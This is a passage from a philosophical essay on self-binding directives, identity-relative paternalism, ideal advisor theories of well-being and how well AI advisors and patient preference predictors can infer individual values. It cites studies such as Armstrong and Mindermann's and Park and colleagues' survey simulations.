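The main worry about self-binding directives is timing. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* explains that patients want early treatment because they have suffered the consequences of late treatment, but that early in an episode it is hard to be sure that someone has lost the capacity to decide. If she has lost it, the directive overrides no competent decision, and Dworkin's argument for precedent autonomy applies. If she hasn't, the staff are enforcing her earlier wishes against a competent decision, as the nobleman's wife did, but they can also detain her.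 *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* observes that many such contracts cover situations in which the patient will most likely still be legally competent.

Even then, there is usually more reason to follow a bipolar patient's directive than the nobleman's pledge. She may have been through several episodes and know what she does in them. She also recovers between episodes, and can then review how staff used the directive and change it if she thinks they were wrong. The young nobleman had never been middle-aged, and once he was, nobody could ask his younger self again. Someone writing a directive about dementia is in the nobleman's position.

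### Stopping people from harming their later selves

Self-binding directives protect an earlier self's plans from a later self, but Wilkinson asks when outsiders should do the reverse. He discusses three competent people whose choices look very foolish. James, who is in his late fifties and in poor health, refuses a COVID-19 vaccine because he thinks it contains a microchip. Jenny, who is pregnant, plans to give birth at home without professional help after joining an online forum, although her baby's position makes a home birth very dangerous. John, who is 50 and healthy, collapses at a party. In his twenties, influenced by a novel, he rolled dice to decide whether to sign a form refusing resuscitation, and he has never revisited the form.

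Wilkinson then imagines other people making these choices for them. A mother who believes in the microchips refuses the vaccine for a disabled James, for instance, or John's husband rolls the dice while John lies on the floor. Everyone would overrule them. Wilkinson wants to know why it should make so much difference that the person harmed is the person choosing. His argument has roughly these steps:

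1. According to Mill's harm principle, others may restrict a competent adult's freedom to prevent harm to other people, but not merely for his own good.
2. If reductionism is true, what matters in a person's relation to a future self is the psychological links between them, and these come in degrees.
3. Where the links are weak, the future self is in important ways like another person.
4. As the links weaken, so do a person's self-interested reasons to avoid harming that self, but the moral reasons against the harm stay as strong as ever.
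5. Strong moral reasons can outweigh weak self-interested ones.
6. So, where the links are weak, others should prevent people from doing to their future selves what it would be justified to prevent them from doing to other people.

The fourth step explains why Wilkinson does not protect all future selves equally. The moral reasons against harming yourself tomorrow are just as strong as those against harming your other future selves. But you also have strong self-interested reasons concerning tomorrow, and he thinks others should defer to your judgement about those. The fifth step comes from Parfit's later work on reasons. For example, a passer-by has stronger reason to save a drowning child than to keep an expensive suit dry.

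The last step is about what we may *prevent* people from doing to others, because some wrongs do not justify force. If Cain won't give part of his liver to save his brother Abel, he may be acting badly, but no surgeon may take it from him. Doctors also may not perform a caesarean on Jenny against her will, even if the woman who would suffer afterwards counted as somebody else. Less intrusive measures might be acceptable. James can refuse his vaccine, because the man at risk this winter is closely linked to the man refusing. John's directive should not bind anyone, because he wrote it in a passing phase about 25 years ago. Wilkinson suggests that old directives could stop being binding unless people formally review them.

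As Wilkinson acknowledges, the principle has the strange consequence that the reasons to intervene could be stronger when a choice risks disability than when it risks death. If James survives COVID-19 with brain damage, there will be a distant future James whom others could have protected, but if he dies, there won't be.

The principle also seems to favour the older nobleman, since we would stop a youth from giving away another man's estates, however much the peasants needed them. Garstman, de Jong and Bernstein raise a similar difficulty about self-sacrifice in one of several commentaries published with Wilkinson's article in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. They imagine Beth, who decides to give a kidney to someone who needs it. Her future self will have only one kidney and a somewhat higher risk of kidney failure. Nobody may take a kidney from another person without permission, even to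 save a life, so the principle seems to forbid Beth's gift. Wilkinson's restriction to weak links answers part of this, because the woman who wakes up after the operation will be closely linked to Beth and can bear its pain and immediate risks as her own. It doesn't answer the point about kidney failure thirty years later, where he has to rely on his claim that weak links strengthen the case for intervening without always making it sufficient. This claim is sensible, but it means that the principle as he words it is too strong.

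Another objection is that nobody can say where a near self ends and a distant one begins. Wilkinson replies that Mill's principle also requires people to judge how much harm is enough, and that ethical boundaries are often vague. Schantz, in *Identity-Relative Paternalism is Internally Incoherent*, argues that the problem is deeper. He imagines an oboist with a fatal illness that is destroying her hearing and dexterity. A drug would let her play for longer but shorten her life by some months. She may later regret losing time with her family if she takes it, or losing her music if she refuses. Either choice might harm a later self with different priorities, so identity-relative paternalism would require others to prevent her both from taking the drug and from refusing it.

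The charge of incoherence seems mistaken. If a guardian had to make this choice for someone else, we would let him choose either option, since both have serious drawbacks and neither is foolish. So the principle would not require us to stop the oboist from doing either. Schantz is more convincing when he says that we can hardly ever predict how a major event will change someone's values. A person who recovers from a serious illness may come to prize independence or dependence on others. Wilkinson admits that this makes Jenny's case hard, because not everyone changes much on becoming a parent. John's case avoids the problem, since the 25 years have passed and his friends can see how he turned out.

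Saunders's *Paternalism, with and without identity* presents a dilemma. If the later self is a different individual, stopping the earlier one from harming it may be permissible, but it isn't paternalism. If they are the same individual, it is paternalism, but we can't justify it by saying they are distinct. Saunders allows that Wilkinson may avoid the dilemma by denying that identity is all or nothing. Wilkinson himself says he could equally well have described such interventions as not really paternalistic. Whether outsiders may intervene matters more than whether we call it paternalism.

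A stronger objection from defenders of autonomy is that outsiders make mistakes and abuse their power. Wilkinson answers that we accept these risks when we decide for patients who lack capacity, and that people also make mistakes about their own future selves. But somebody else has to decide for an unconscious patient, whereas Jenny can decide for herself. Overruling her would be demeaning in the way White's symbolic reason describes, even if it turned out well. Cancelling John's directive demeans nobody, because he is unconscious when the question arises and nothing suggests he has cared about the dice in decades.

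## How can what a person endorses differ from what is good for them?

Anyone who would override James's refusal of the vaccine for the sake of his later self assumes that something can be good for James even if he rejects it. That seems possible, since he is wrong about the microchip. But a choice can conflict with what he wants at the time, what he thinks on reflection, or what he would think if he knew more, and these are different mistakes.

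A person's endorsed interests are the things they accept, on consideration, as good for them. These can differ from their actual interests, which are what would in fact make their life go better, whether or not they accept it. Suppose Tess is trying to give up smoking. She wants a cigarette with her morning coffee, but when she thinks it over, she believes that she should stop and that a herbal tonic will help. Stopping and taking the tonic are therefore both among her endorsed interests. Unknown to Tess, the tonic is damaging her liver, and if she were better informed she would endorse nicotine patches instead. Tess also has no close friends and thinks friendship is for weak people. Suppose she would still think so if she knew every relevant fact, but her life would go better with a friend in it. Friendship would then be among her actual interests.

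Philosophers disagree about whether anything is good for people in this last way, but any two of the four can at least seem to differ.

| Pair | Example |
|---|---|
| Wants now / endorses now | Tess wants the cigarette but endorses refusing it |
| Wants now / would endorse if informed | A thirsty man wants to drink what he thinks is water, but it is poison |
| Wants now / good for them | A woman longs to marry her school sweetheart, but the marriage would be miserable |
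| Endorses now / would endorse if informed | Tess endorses the tonic but wouldn't if she knew about her liver |
| Endorses now / good for them | A woman whose parents kept her out of school sincerely thinks education would do nothing for her |
| Would endorse if informed / good for them | Tess would reject friendship whatever she learned, though her life might go better with it |

The first example is temptation and the second is misinformation. The poison example comes from Loeb's *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995), and the doomed marriage from Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009). The woman without schooling has an adaptive preference, meaning that she has come to want less because her options are poor, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

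Suppose Hannah grew up on a farm in the 1850s without an education and thinks she is better off without one. Her opinion is poor evidence that she is right, because she would probably hold it even if she were wrong. Fitting one's wants to one's options isn't always suspect. A runner who takes up chess after injuring her knee remembers running and can say what she has lost, but Hannah has never been able to compare life with and without an education.

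If Hannah thinks girls can't learn to read, a week with a literate cousin might change her mind. But she may know that she could learn, and have come to value contentment with her place more than anything books could offer. Then no missing fact explains her preference, and anyone who thinks she is losing something needs a standard other than her informed opinion.

Self-modification would let people deliberately adapt their desires to their circumstances. A violinist who can't find work might pay a surgeon to remove her wish to perform. Afterwards she would have everything she wanted, but her satisfaction would be no better evidence of a good life than Idris's would be if his surgeon had installed it.

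### Asking a better-informed self

Many philosophers have tried to correct people's mistakes about what is good for them by appealing only to those people's own attitudes. John Stuart Mill proposed that the better of two options is the one preferred by someone fully acquainted with both. Later writers, including Henry Sidgwick, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton, developed similar ideas into what philosophers now call full-information or ideal advisor theories.

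On Railton's account, quoted in Murphy (1999), a person's good is what he would want himself to want, or to pursue, if he considered his present situation with full and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances, and made no mistakes in reasoning about the facts or about how to achieve his ends. To apply this to Tess, we imagine a version of her who knows what the tonic does, what patches do and what each possible future would be like, and ask what this advisor would want the actual Tess to want. On this account, the advisor's wishes make something good for Tess, rather than merely indicating that it is.

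We have to ask what the advisor would want for Tess as she is, not what the advisor would want for herself. An advisor with perfect self-control could safely keep a packet of cigarettes in the kitchen, but she would want Tess to throw it away. The advisor also doesn't need to see a doctor, since she already knows everything the doctor could tell her, but Tess might. Sušnik discusses this kind of case, in which a person has a reason to act because she is not her better self.

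Ideal advisor theories also explain how people can fail to want what would benefit them. Sobel observes that someone who has never tasted pineapple may have no desire for it and still be better off eating some if she would love it.

David Enoch has asked why anyone who thinks desires make things good should want to improve, or "idealise", the desires first. Sobel reports that Enoch compares this to repairing a watch. We put a new battery in a watch because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a working watch tracks it better. If the time were whatever the watch showed, we would have no reason to repair the watch. Enoch suspects that philosophers who idealise desires are likewise trying to track a good that exists independently of those desires.

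Sobel replies that a desire rests on an idea of what its object is like, and that idea may be false. Tess wants the harmless tonic she imagines and, in a sense, not the real one. Correcting her idea is like having someone cleanse her palate between ice creams, so that the last flavour doesn't affect her judgement of the next. A researcher can do this without knowing which flavour she will prefer. Sobel's reply is a convincing reason to give the advisor accurate information about the options, but not to make her calmer or kinder than Tess, as many descriptions of ideal advisors also do.

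### Comparing all the lives you might lead

Sobel had earlier argued, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), that the theory is unworkable because no single point of view can take in and compare all the lives a person might lead. In the LessWrong post *Against utilitarianism*, Gwern reconstructs the argument by asking how the advisor could learn about those lives.

For some experiences, a person who relies on descriptions may lack information that she can get only by having the experience, as Paul claims about becoming a parent.

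She might live the lives one after another and remember them all, but then the earlier lives would affect how she experiences the later ones. Sobel's example is a first kiss. Someone who remembers many first kisses can't learn what the next one would be like for a person who has never kissed anybody.

Or she might forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. She would then have experienced every life as it really was, but her verdicts could conflict. Suppose that as a nun she rated the convent at 9 and family life at 4, and that as a mother she rated the convent at 3 and family life at 8. If both verdicts count equally, each life scores 6. To choose between the lives, she has to decide how much weight to give each verdict, so even with more information she has the same problem Mara faced with M1.

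Sobel adds, in a passage Murphy quotes, that the limitations the theory removes play a fundamental part in shaping our capacity to value things as we do. A person with endless time and no ignorance might not care about a first kiss, or about finishing a novel before she dies.

Gwern replies that the argument works only if the advisor must never make a mistake. If she may make small ones, she can do without some information and tolerate some conflict between her verdicts. Stephen Campbell similarly thinks that a ranking of lives can be accurate without being perfectly precise, and points out that we can't compare ice creams perfectly either. Anton Tupa argues that an advisor could assess a life without living it, since he doubts that knowing what something is like is itself an evaluation.

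These replies work for many comparisons. A commenter on Gwern's post contrasts a day spent reading a good book with a day spent being beaten up by baboons, and any advisor could easily choose between them. The replies help less with radical self-modification, where the options often differ in what the person would value rather than in how well they would serve her present values. By 2009, Sobel himself thought informed-desire accounts were still the most plausible theories of well-being available, though he did not claim to have answered every objection to them.

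### Is the advisor still you?

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the ideal behind these accounts as a bird's-eye view that would include the point of view a person would have in each of her possible lives. She doubts that anyone could have such a view, and argues that even if an advisor could, the advisor's wishes might have no authority over the actual person.

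Norlin (1995), reviewing the article, illustrates the second argument with a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her advisor needs empathy to understand what this is like for the friends, and might therefore want her to be more tactful. But if the woman has no empathy herself, it is unclear why she should care what the advisor wants. Norlin compares her to a person who hates chocolate and learns that an imaginary chocolate-loving version of herself would order the chocolate pie.

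This comparison is unfair to Railton, because an advisor who loves chocolate but knows that the actual person hates it wouldn't want her to order the pie. The example of the friends is harder to answer, because empathy could change the advisor's view of what makes a good life for the woman, as well as what the advisor herself would enjoy.

Rosati's objection brings back the question of identity, because the advisor is in effect a hypothetical successor of the person she advises. A doctor can advise Tess well without being Tess, because the doctor only reports what is good for her. But if an advisor's wishes are what *make* something good for Tess, it matters whether those wishes are in some sense her own.

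Suppose Mara's advisor has lived ten thousand possible lives and forgotten none of them. She remembers Mara's life, so the sentence Mara wrote does not rule her out. But if the experience has transformed her values, she fails More's test, which requires a person's core values to last. We could require the idealisation to stop before the advisor becomes someone else, but then we would need an identity criterion before we could find out what is good for Mara. Mara could not rely on her advisor to tell her which criterion is right, because a different criterion might have produced a different advisor.

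One reply is that the advisor doesn't have to be identical to Mara. If Parfit is right that Relation R is what matters, strong psychological links may be enough for the advisor to speak for Mara. But these links come in degrees, which suggests that the advisor's authority weakens as she learns and changes more, even though her information is improving.

Norlin suggests limiting the advisor's information instead, perhaps to everything the actual person is capable of knowing. He thinks Rosati could accept such a theory, because she refers to ordinary favourable conditions, in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Such an advisor would stay recognisable and could still warn Tess about the tonic. But she might not help Hannah if a lifetime of restriction had made Hannah unable to appreciate any other life.

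Rosati also complains that the theory ties people to their present motives and so can't help them decide what kind of person to be. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's motives include her ideals. If the blunt friend wishes she were kinder, an empathetic advisor is appealing to a motive she already has. Rosati's objection still applies if she has no such ideal.

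### Spread, muddle and distance

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, applied a similar idea to the whole of humanity in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wished to be. In a later version, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, he recommends this aim only to developers who are extremely confident that they can give an AI complicated goals.

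Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A, but his volition is for box B. His volition is harder to determine when finding out would require years of education and thinking about new moral questions, and Yudkowsky introduced three rough measures of this difficulty.

*Spread* is how unpredictable the result is. Fred may have a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can calculate. *Muddle* is how far his wishes contradict themselves. Fred is muddled if he would reject a banana when he got one and complain when he didn't. Bykvist's chooser, who always prefers the option not taken, is muddled in the same way. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the present Fred. At a short distance, he would readily agree once someone explained it. At a medium distance, it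 would seem obvious to him only after long education and argument. At a long distance, he would find it incomprehensible.

Yudkowsky thought that people helping Fred should normally do only what he would readily agree to, because people predict one another badly and are too fond of interfering for someone else's good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept his decision. Yudkowsky would let an AI extrapolate further from Fred's present views, but the further it went, the less weight its conclusions would carry, and its positive instructions would lose weight faster than its warnings. For example, an 80 per cent chance that our remote future selves will prize cheesecake for reasons we can't understand might not justify filling our lives with cheesecake, but it probably does justify stopping people from destroying it all.

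This asymmetry makes sense for irreversible self-modifications. If Mara heeded a distant version of herself who said "don't", she would keep her other options open, but taking the advice to "become M1" would mean giving up her present values for reasons she couldn't follow. Refusing can also be irreversible, though. If Mara were dying and could survive only as an upload, she might die because she heeded a warning from a self she couldn't understand.

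Another of Yudkowsky's examples concerns self-modification more directly. Fred plans to kill Steve out of hatred, though he says he is protecting others. He also hopes to stop hating people one day, and with less hatred he would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky thinks Fred's volition does not include the killing, and calls this a medium-distance extrapolation. He suspects that if people routinely modified themselves, they would treat Fred's predictable regret about the killing like his regret at opening the wrong box.

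But Fred regrets choosing box A because he has learned a fact, whereas he would regret the plan because he had changed. If a surgeon made Fred hate Steve even more, Fred might regret having spared him. Fred's existing wish to be less hateful favours the first change, so the example supports Yudkowsky only because it begins with one of Fred's own ideals.

### Many idealised selves

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that there are many ways to idealise a person and no independent standard for choosing the right one. An idealisation is meant to turn a person's tangle of habits, feelings and beliefs into a set of values. If those values were already written down somewhere in the brain, we could add information and check that they stayed the same. They are not, and because the idealisation's output defines what is good for the person, there is no separate answer to check it against.

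He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or bad arguments but reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do this to her. Her ideal advisor will see the book as a revelation if she has read it, but may see it as a kind of brainwashing if she hasn't. If the advisor must be fully informed, it seems she must read it, but the order of her experiences could matter too. An advisor who first spent a year nursing the sick might remain an altruist, while one who began with the novel might never see the point of nursing.

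An advisor with full information would still need a way to settle conflicts among her values. We could specify that she should be calm, empathetic and consistent, but choosing those traits is a value judgement, and someone else could prefer passion to calm.

We might instead let the actual person choose how to be idealised, but she may be torn about that too, and her choice could be mistaken. If she wanted to be protected from unwelcome facts, her idealised self would advise her without knowing them. Letting her idealised self choose is circular, since we would first need to know which self that is, and almost any procedure could produce a self who approved of that procedure.

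The different procedures might all lead to roughly the same values. Even if they don't, Carlsmith allows that they may agree on a good deal. If none of the plausible versions of him would want to spend his life eating bricks, doing so would be a mistake for him, whatever else they disagreed about. That much agreement is enough to conclude that the tonic is bad for Tess. Such agreement helps less when someone is choosing between two very different characters, because the plausible versions of her are most likely to disagree about that choice.

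A person with firm convictions can lose a cause or a way of life she now cares about if she defers to an idealised self that an arbitrary procedure has taught to despise it. Deferring is therefore not always sensible, even if she would learn what is good for her when her idealised selves converge, and no answer is better than any other when they don't. Carlsmith concludes that hypothetical selves are only candidate advisors, and that deciding which of them to trust is partly a way of deciding who to be. This response is honest, but it gives up the hope that ideal advisors could tell people what is good for them before they choose.

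### Goods that need no endorsement

An objective theory of well-being avoids the need to choose among idealised selves. *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, a working paper from the Happier Lives Institute, names three standard accounts of well-being: hedonism, desire theories and the objective list. Hedonists think that only pleasure is good for people in itself and only pain is bad. Desire theorists, including those who appeal to ideal advisors, think that what is good for people depends on what they want or would want. According to objective list theories, things such as friendship, knowledge and achievement make a person's life better whether or not she wants them or ever would. Dworkin's critical interests are similar.

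On an objectivist view, endorsement isn't sufficient for something to be good for a person. John Rawls imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. The man might keep counting even with full information, and Rawls accepted that counting grass would then be good for him, but an objectivist can say he is wasting his life. Endorsement isn't necessary either, so friendship could benefit Tess and education could benefit Hannah even though both women sincerely reject them. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, discusses James Griffin's related claim that it is reasonable to desire only what is desirable, valuable or good. If so, good informed desires respond to value rather than create it.

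Adaptive preferences are among the best evidence for this view. It seems that Hannah's parents would have harmed her even if they had made her thoroughly content. But objectivists also need to say what belongs on the list and why, and people have often been confident that some life was good for others who turned out to have sound reasons for refusing it. Hannah's parents, for example, may have thought that domestic work was objectively good for girls.

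A more basic objection is that a good the person could never accept is not good *for* her, even if it is valuable in some other way. In *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, Robert Noggle describes the underlying thought that the ends by which we judge someone's life must not be completely alien to her own. Railton likewise wanted to avoid an intolerably alienating account of people's good. If Tess acquired a devoted friend but could never care about the friend or enjoy her company, it would be hard to say what the friendship did for Tess.

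An objectivist can answer that friendship partly consists in caring about the friend, so Tess would not yet have the good on the list. Friendship would then require some kind of acceptance after all, but other goods might not. Knowing the truth about her health might benefit Tess even if she hated knowing it.

The objection also depends on what "could never accept" means. As the pineapple example shows, something can suit a person before she accepts it. But if acceptance after any change counts, the requirement excludes almost nothing, because a surgeon could make Tess accept almost anything. To be useful, the requirement must count only changes after which the good would still be a good for her. M1 might love a life that Mara could come to accept only by becoming M1. Whether that life could be good for Mara then depends on whether M1 would be Mara, or at least whether Mara has the same kind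 of reason to care about M1 as about herself.

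## How well can an AI advisor infer what a person values?

An AI advisor is a system that helps someone make decisions and may build a model of her values. Unlike an ideal advisor, which knows everything relevant about the person it advises, it must rely on evidence. In Mara's case, this could include her answers to questions, records of what she has done and anything she has written.

The simplest method is to ask Mara what she values, in a questionnaire or a conversation, but she may not be able to report all of it. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, suggest adding choice experiments, in which people repeatedly choose between options that trade one thing for another. Mara might have to choose between losing her memories of school and losing some of her patience. The advisor could also use records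 of her conduct, such as her purchases and past medical decisions.

A system can use her writing in two main ways. In fine-tuning, developers train a language model further on her text, so that it keeps its general command of language but answers more as she would. They can give some of the text more weight, for example by training more often on her answers about health than on her shopping history. In retrieval, the model stays as it is, and the system searches her writing for passages relevant to each question and supplies them to the model with the question.

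In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested fine-tuning and retrieval on about ten years of one volunteer's private messages, using a fairly small language model. Seven friends and five strangers ranked the volunteer's real replies against simulated ones. The strangers preferred some of the simulations to the real replies, but the friends ranked the real replies first most often. Fine-tuning was better at capturing the volunteer's style, and retrieval was better at capturing opinions. Adding older messages made the simulation more accurate until the messages covered about eight years, after which accuracy levelled off and fell slightly. This was one person and one small model, but the last result is what we would expect if people change, since ten years of Mara's messages would include opinions she no longer holds.

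### Values and mistakes

Suppose a system knew exactly what Tess, the smoker, would do in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that it still couldn't work out what she wants from this alone. They use three terms to describe a person. Tess's reward function, R, measures how much she values each action in each situation. Her policy, π, is what she does in each situation. Her planner, p, is whatever turns her values into actions, including her biases and mistakes. So p(R) = π. The system knows π and has to find both p and R, which is like being told that two numbers add up to ten and having to work out what they are.

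When Tess lights a cigarette with her coffee, she may want it and be acting sensibly, or she may want to stop and be giving in to temptation. Any reward function at all will fit her conduct if we pair it with a suitable planner. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three absurd pairs that fit everything a person ever does:

1. Tess values nothing, and her planner produces her actual conduct whatever her values are.
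2. Tess values doing exactly what she does, and she is perfectly rational.
3. Tess values doing anything except what she does, and she always picks the worst option by her own standards.

Watching Tess for longer can't rule any of these out. Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when theories fit the data equally well, doesn't help much either. The absurd explanations are very simple, because they need little more than a description of her conduct. A sensible explanation has to include both what she wants and how she tends to fall short of it. Reversing the signs in the sensible explanation produces one that is about as simple, but in which she wants the opposite. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because the length of an explanation depends on the language we write it in.

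To infer a person's values from their behavior, an AI system needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about people's values or errors that observation alone can't supply. A common one is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they make random mistakes but choose better options more often than worse ones. This fails when the mistakes are systematic. If a man plans every evening to start a diary but puts it off for twenty years, a system that makes this assumption will infer that he doesn't want one. Other researchers have built particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, into their models.

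An advisor may still be able to infer values despite this result. People often agree that a friend is making a mistake, so they must share some assumptions that an advisor could use too. But asking people what they want doesn't avoid the problem, because answering is also behavior, and we can learn from it only by assuming that the person is honest and knows her own mind. In Mara's case, the second assumption is in doubt.

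Medical records can also mislead a model about what a patient values. According to *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025), Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, which reflects both cultural differences and historical mistrust. If a model trained on these records predicted that a Black patient would want resuscitation, the prediction might reflect distrust of doctors rather than a wish to live longer no matter what.

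### An update on Mara

Suppose an advisor considers two hypotheses, that Mara cares most about memory and that she cares most about values, and starts by giving each a probability of one half. It then looks at her conduct, including the diary she never kept and her years of work for causes. It estimates that someone who cared most about memory would behave like this with probability 0.3, and someone who cared most about values with probability 0.6. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that she cares most about values becomes

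(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.30 ÷ 0.45 = 2/3.

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the probability of someone's conduct given her values, here 0.3, is undefined until we say how likely she is to make various mistakes. Suppose that people who care most about memory would behave like Mara with probability 0.1 if they act on that value, and 0.7 if they habitually put off what matters to them. The advisor gets 0.3 if it assumes that a third of people who care most about memory are procrastinators. The table shows the results of other assumptions, with the 0.6 unchanged.

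| Assumed share of procrastinators | Probability of her conduct if memory matters most | Resulting probability that values matter most |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 86% |
| One third | 0.3 | 67% |
| One half | 0.4 | 60% |
| Five sixths | 0.6 | 50% |
| All | 0.7 | 46% |

Being unsure about the 0.3 doesn't change the answer if the average stays the same. If the advisor thinks the true figure is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, the average is 0.3 and the answer is still two thirds. But the average may be wrong, and more evidence of the same kind can then make the error worse. Imagine two advisors who see the same five independent pieces of conduct like this one and disagree only about how often people neglect what they love. One uses 0.3 each time and ends up 97 per cent sure that Mara cares most about values. The other uses 0.7 and ends up 68 per cent sure that she cares most about memory.

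Starting with equal probabilities also leaves out the sentence Mara wrote. If caring most about memory would make her four times as likely to write it, including it would reduce the probability from two thirds to one third. But the factor of four is another guess about how well people know themselves.

### Predicting treatment choices

An advisor can predict what someone will choose without knowing why, so predictions are easier to test than inferences about values. Medicine has the most developed proposals. When a patient can't decide and has left no usable advance directive, relatives often have to choose as she would have chosen. To test how well they do this, researchers ask competent people what treatment they would choose in hypothetical illnesses, and ask someone close to each person to predict the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*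 describes a review of 16 such studies, covering 2,595 pairs. According to Howard and colleagues, surrogates in studies of this kind are right 54 to 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a patient preference predictor in 2014, though *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the idea back to 2007. Their predictor would use large surveys of how treatment choices vary with characteristics such as age, sex and religion to estimate what a particular patient would want. Critics objected that this ignores the patient's own reasons, so Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version, a language model fine-tuned on the patient's own text and records. They describe a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue.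 The original predictor might show that most young women like her would refuse it, while the personalised one might find signs in her writing that she would accept.

Nobody yet knows whether a personalised patient preference predictor would work. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, a reply to their critics, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) say that they have not yet completed or formally tested a detailed prototype. *Patient preference predictors revisited* reports that no hospital had adopted any patient preference predictor 18 years after the idea was first proposed.

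The closest thing to a test is *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke and colleagues, 2025), which used survey data on 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used information that health records are likely to contain, and a third used more detail about personal preferences. All three did better than the participants' partners, and the best accuracy was 70.6 per cent. This is encouraging, though a model that predicted the majority answer for everyone could also score well if the majority were large. The study did not use a language model, and there seems to be no published test of how well language models predict individual patients' treatment choices.

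Even a perfect record of what a patient once wanted could mislead her doctors, because her preferences may have changed. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' preferences about end-of-life care were stable, but those of about 30 per cent changed unpredictably. Asking a patient who recovers doesn't fully settle whether a prediction of her preferences was right. Earp and colleagues note in their reply that she may not give the answer she would have given before her illness, and that it may even be doubtful whether she is the same person.

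### Predicting survey answers

Researchers have tested language models much more thoroughly on surveys. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI system interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also completed surveys and played economic games for real money. In the latest version of the study, the researchers gave this material to Claude Opus 5.5, a language model released in 2026, and asked it to answer as each person would. The table shows how often various methods matched the participants' answers to the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion and family.

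| Basis for the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The commonest answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| The person's demographics | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best simulation closed about two thirds of the gap between giving everyone the most common answer and matching people as well as they matched themselves. This helps answer an objection to personalised patient predictors. Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that if a patient's records contain relevant evidence of her preferences, people can read it for themselves, and that if they don't, the model will fall back on patterns in the population. But records can also contain indirect clues. The interviews in Park and colleagues' study directly answered only about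 one scored question in ten, but gave some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions studying full time probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. A model may be good at combining such clues, though relatives would still want to see them.

The simulations did less well in the economic games, where they were no better than the average choice at predicting how much money people would share or keep, and interviews didn't help. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal people's stated values but not how those values translate into behaviour. An advisor that had interviewed Mara at length might therefore predict what she would say about survival but not what she would do.

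Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, are more pessimistic. They divide each answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. In four datasets, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using a language model. To check whether the deviations were mostly random, they looked at a survey in which about 2,000 people had answered some questions twice. About 61 per cent of the variation in deviations was stable, and most of this was specific to particular questions, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes coriander. The language model recovered about a tenth of this stable, question-specific part, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58 per cent.

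The two studies are probably compatible. In Ahn and colleagues' data, the model recovered about a quarter of the question-specific part when people were asked which policies they supported, but less than 1 per cent on other subjects. Many of the questions in the General Social Survey are about politics and religion, where one opinion often predicts another. It isn't obvious that someone's politics or personality would predict whether she thinks she could survive losing her memories.

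Both studies also show why an AI's accuracy should be compared with that of a simple baseline. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) describes a digital twin, a simulation of one person, that answered survey questions only when it was confident and left the other 49 per cent to the person. Its answers were off by an average of 0.97 points on a seven-point scale, but guessing the average answer might have done as well. *SOLAR* (2025) used GPT-4o, an older language model, to predict how individual Reddit users would judge other people's behaviour, based on what they had written before. Two of the users called behaviour unacceptable less than 8 per cent of the time, so a program that always answered "acceptable" would be right about them in more than 92 per cent of cases without any information about their morals. The researchers therefore gave both verdicts equal weight when scoring predictions.

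None of these tests measured whether a model could predict someone's identity criterion, but such a test is possible. In the experiment by Woike and colleagues, participants divided compensation between two continuers. A model could try to predict each participant's division from their interviews and history. Its predictions would have to be more accurate than the average division to show that they reflected anything about the individual. Until someone tries this, the best guide to what Mara will say about survival is probably what she said last time, though her answers could be consistent and still misdescribe what she cares about.

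### Advice that changes what it measures

An AI advisor that talks to a person, rather than only observing her, may change the values it is trying to infer. Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, propose a personalised moral advisor that would keep track of a user's shifting values. Their example is an environmentalist deciding whether to fly to see her distant family. She may not know whether her environmental commitments or seeing her family matters more to her until she decides, and deciding may partly determine the answer. Giubilini and colleagues think that help from outside this process could be useful, but an advisor she listens to becomes part of the process.

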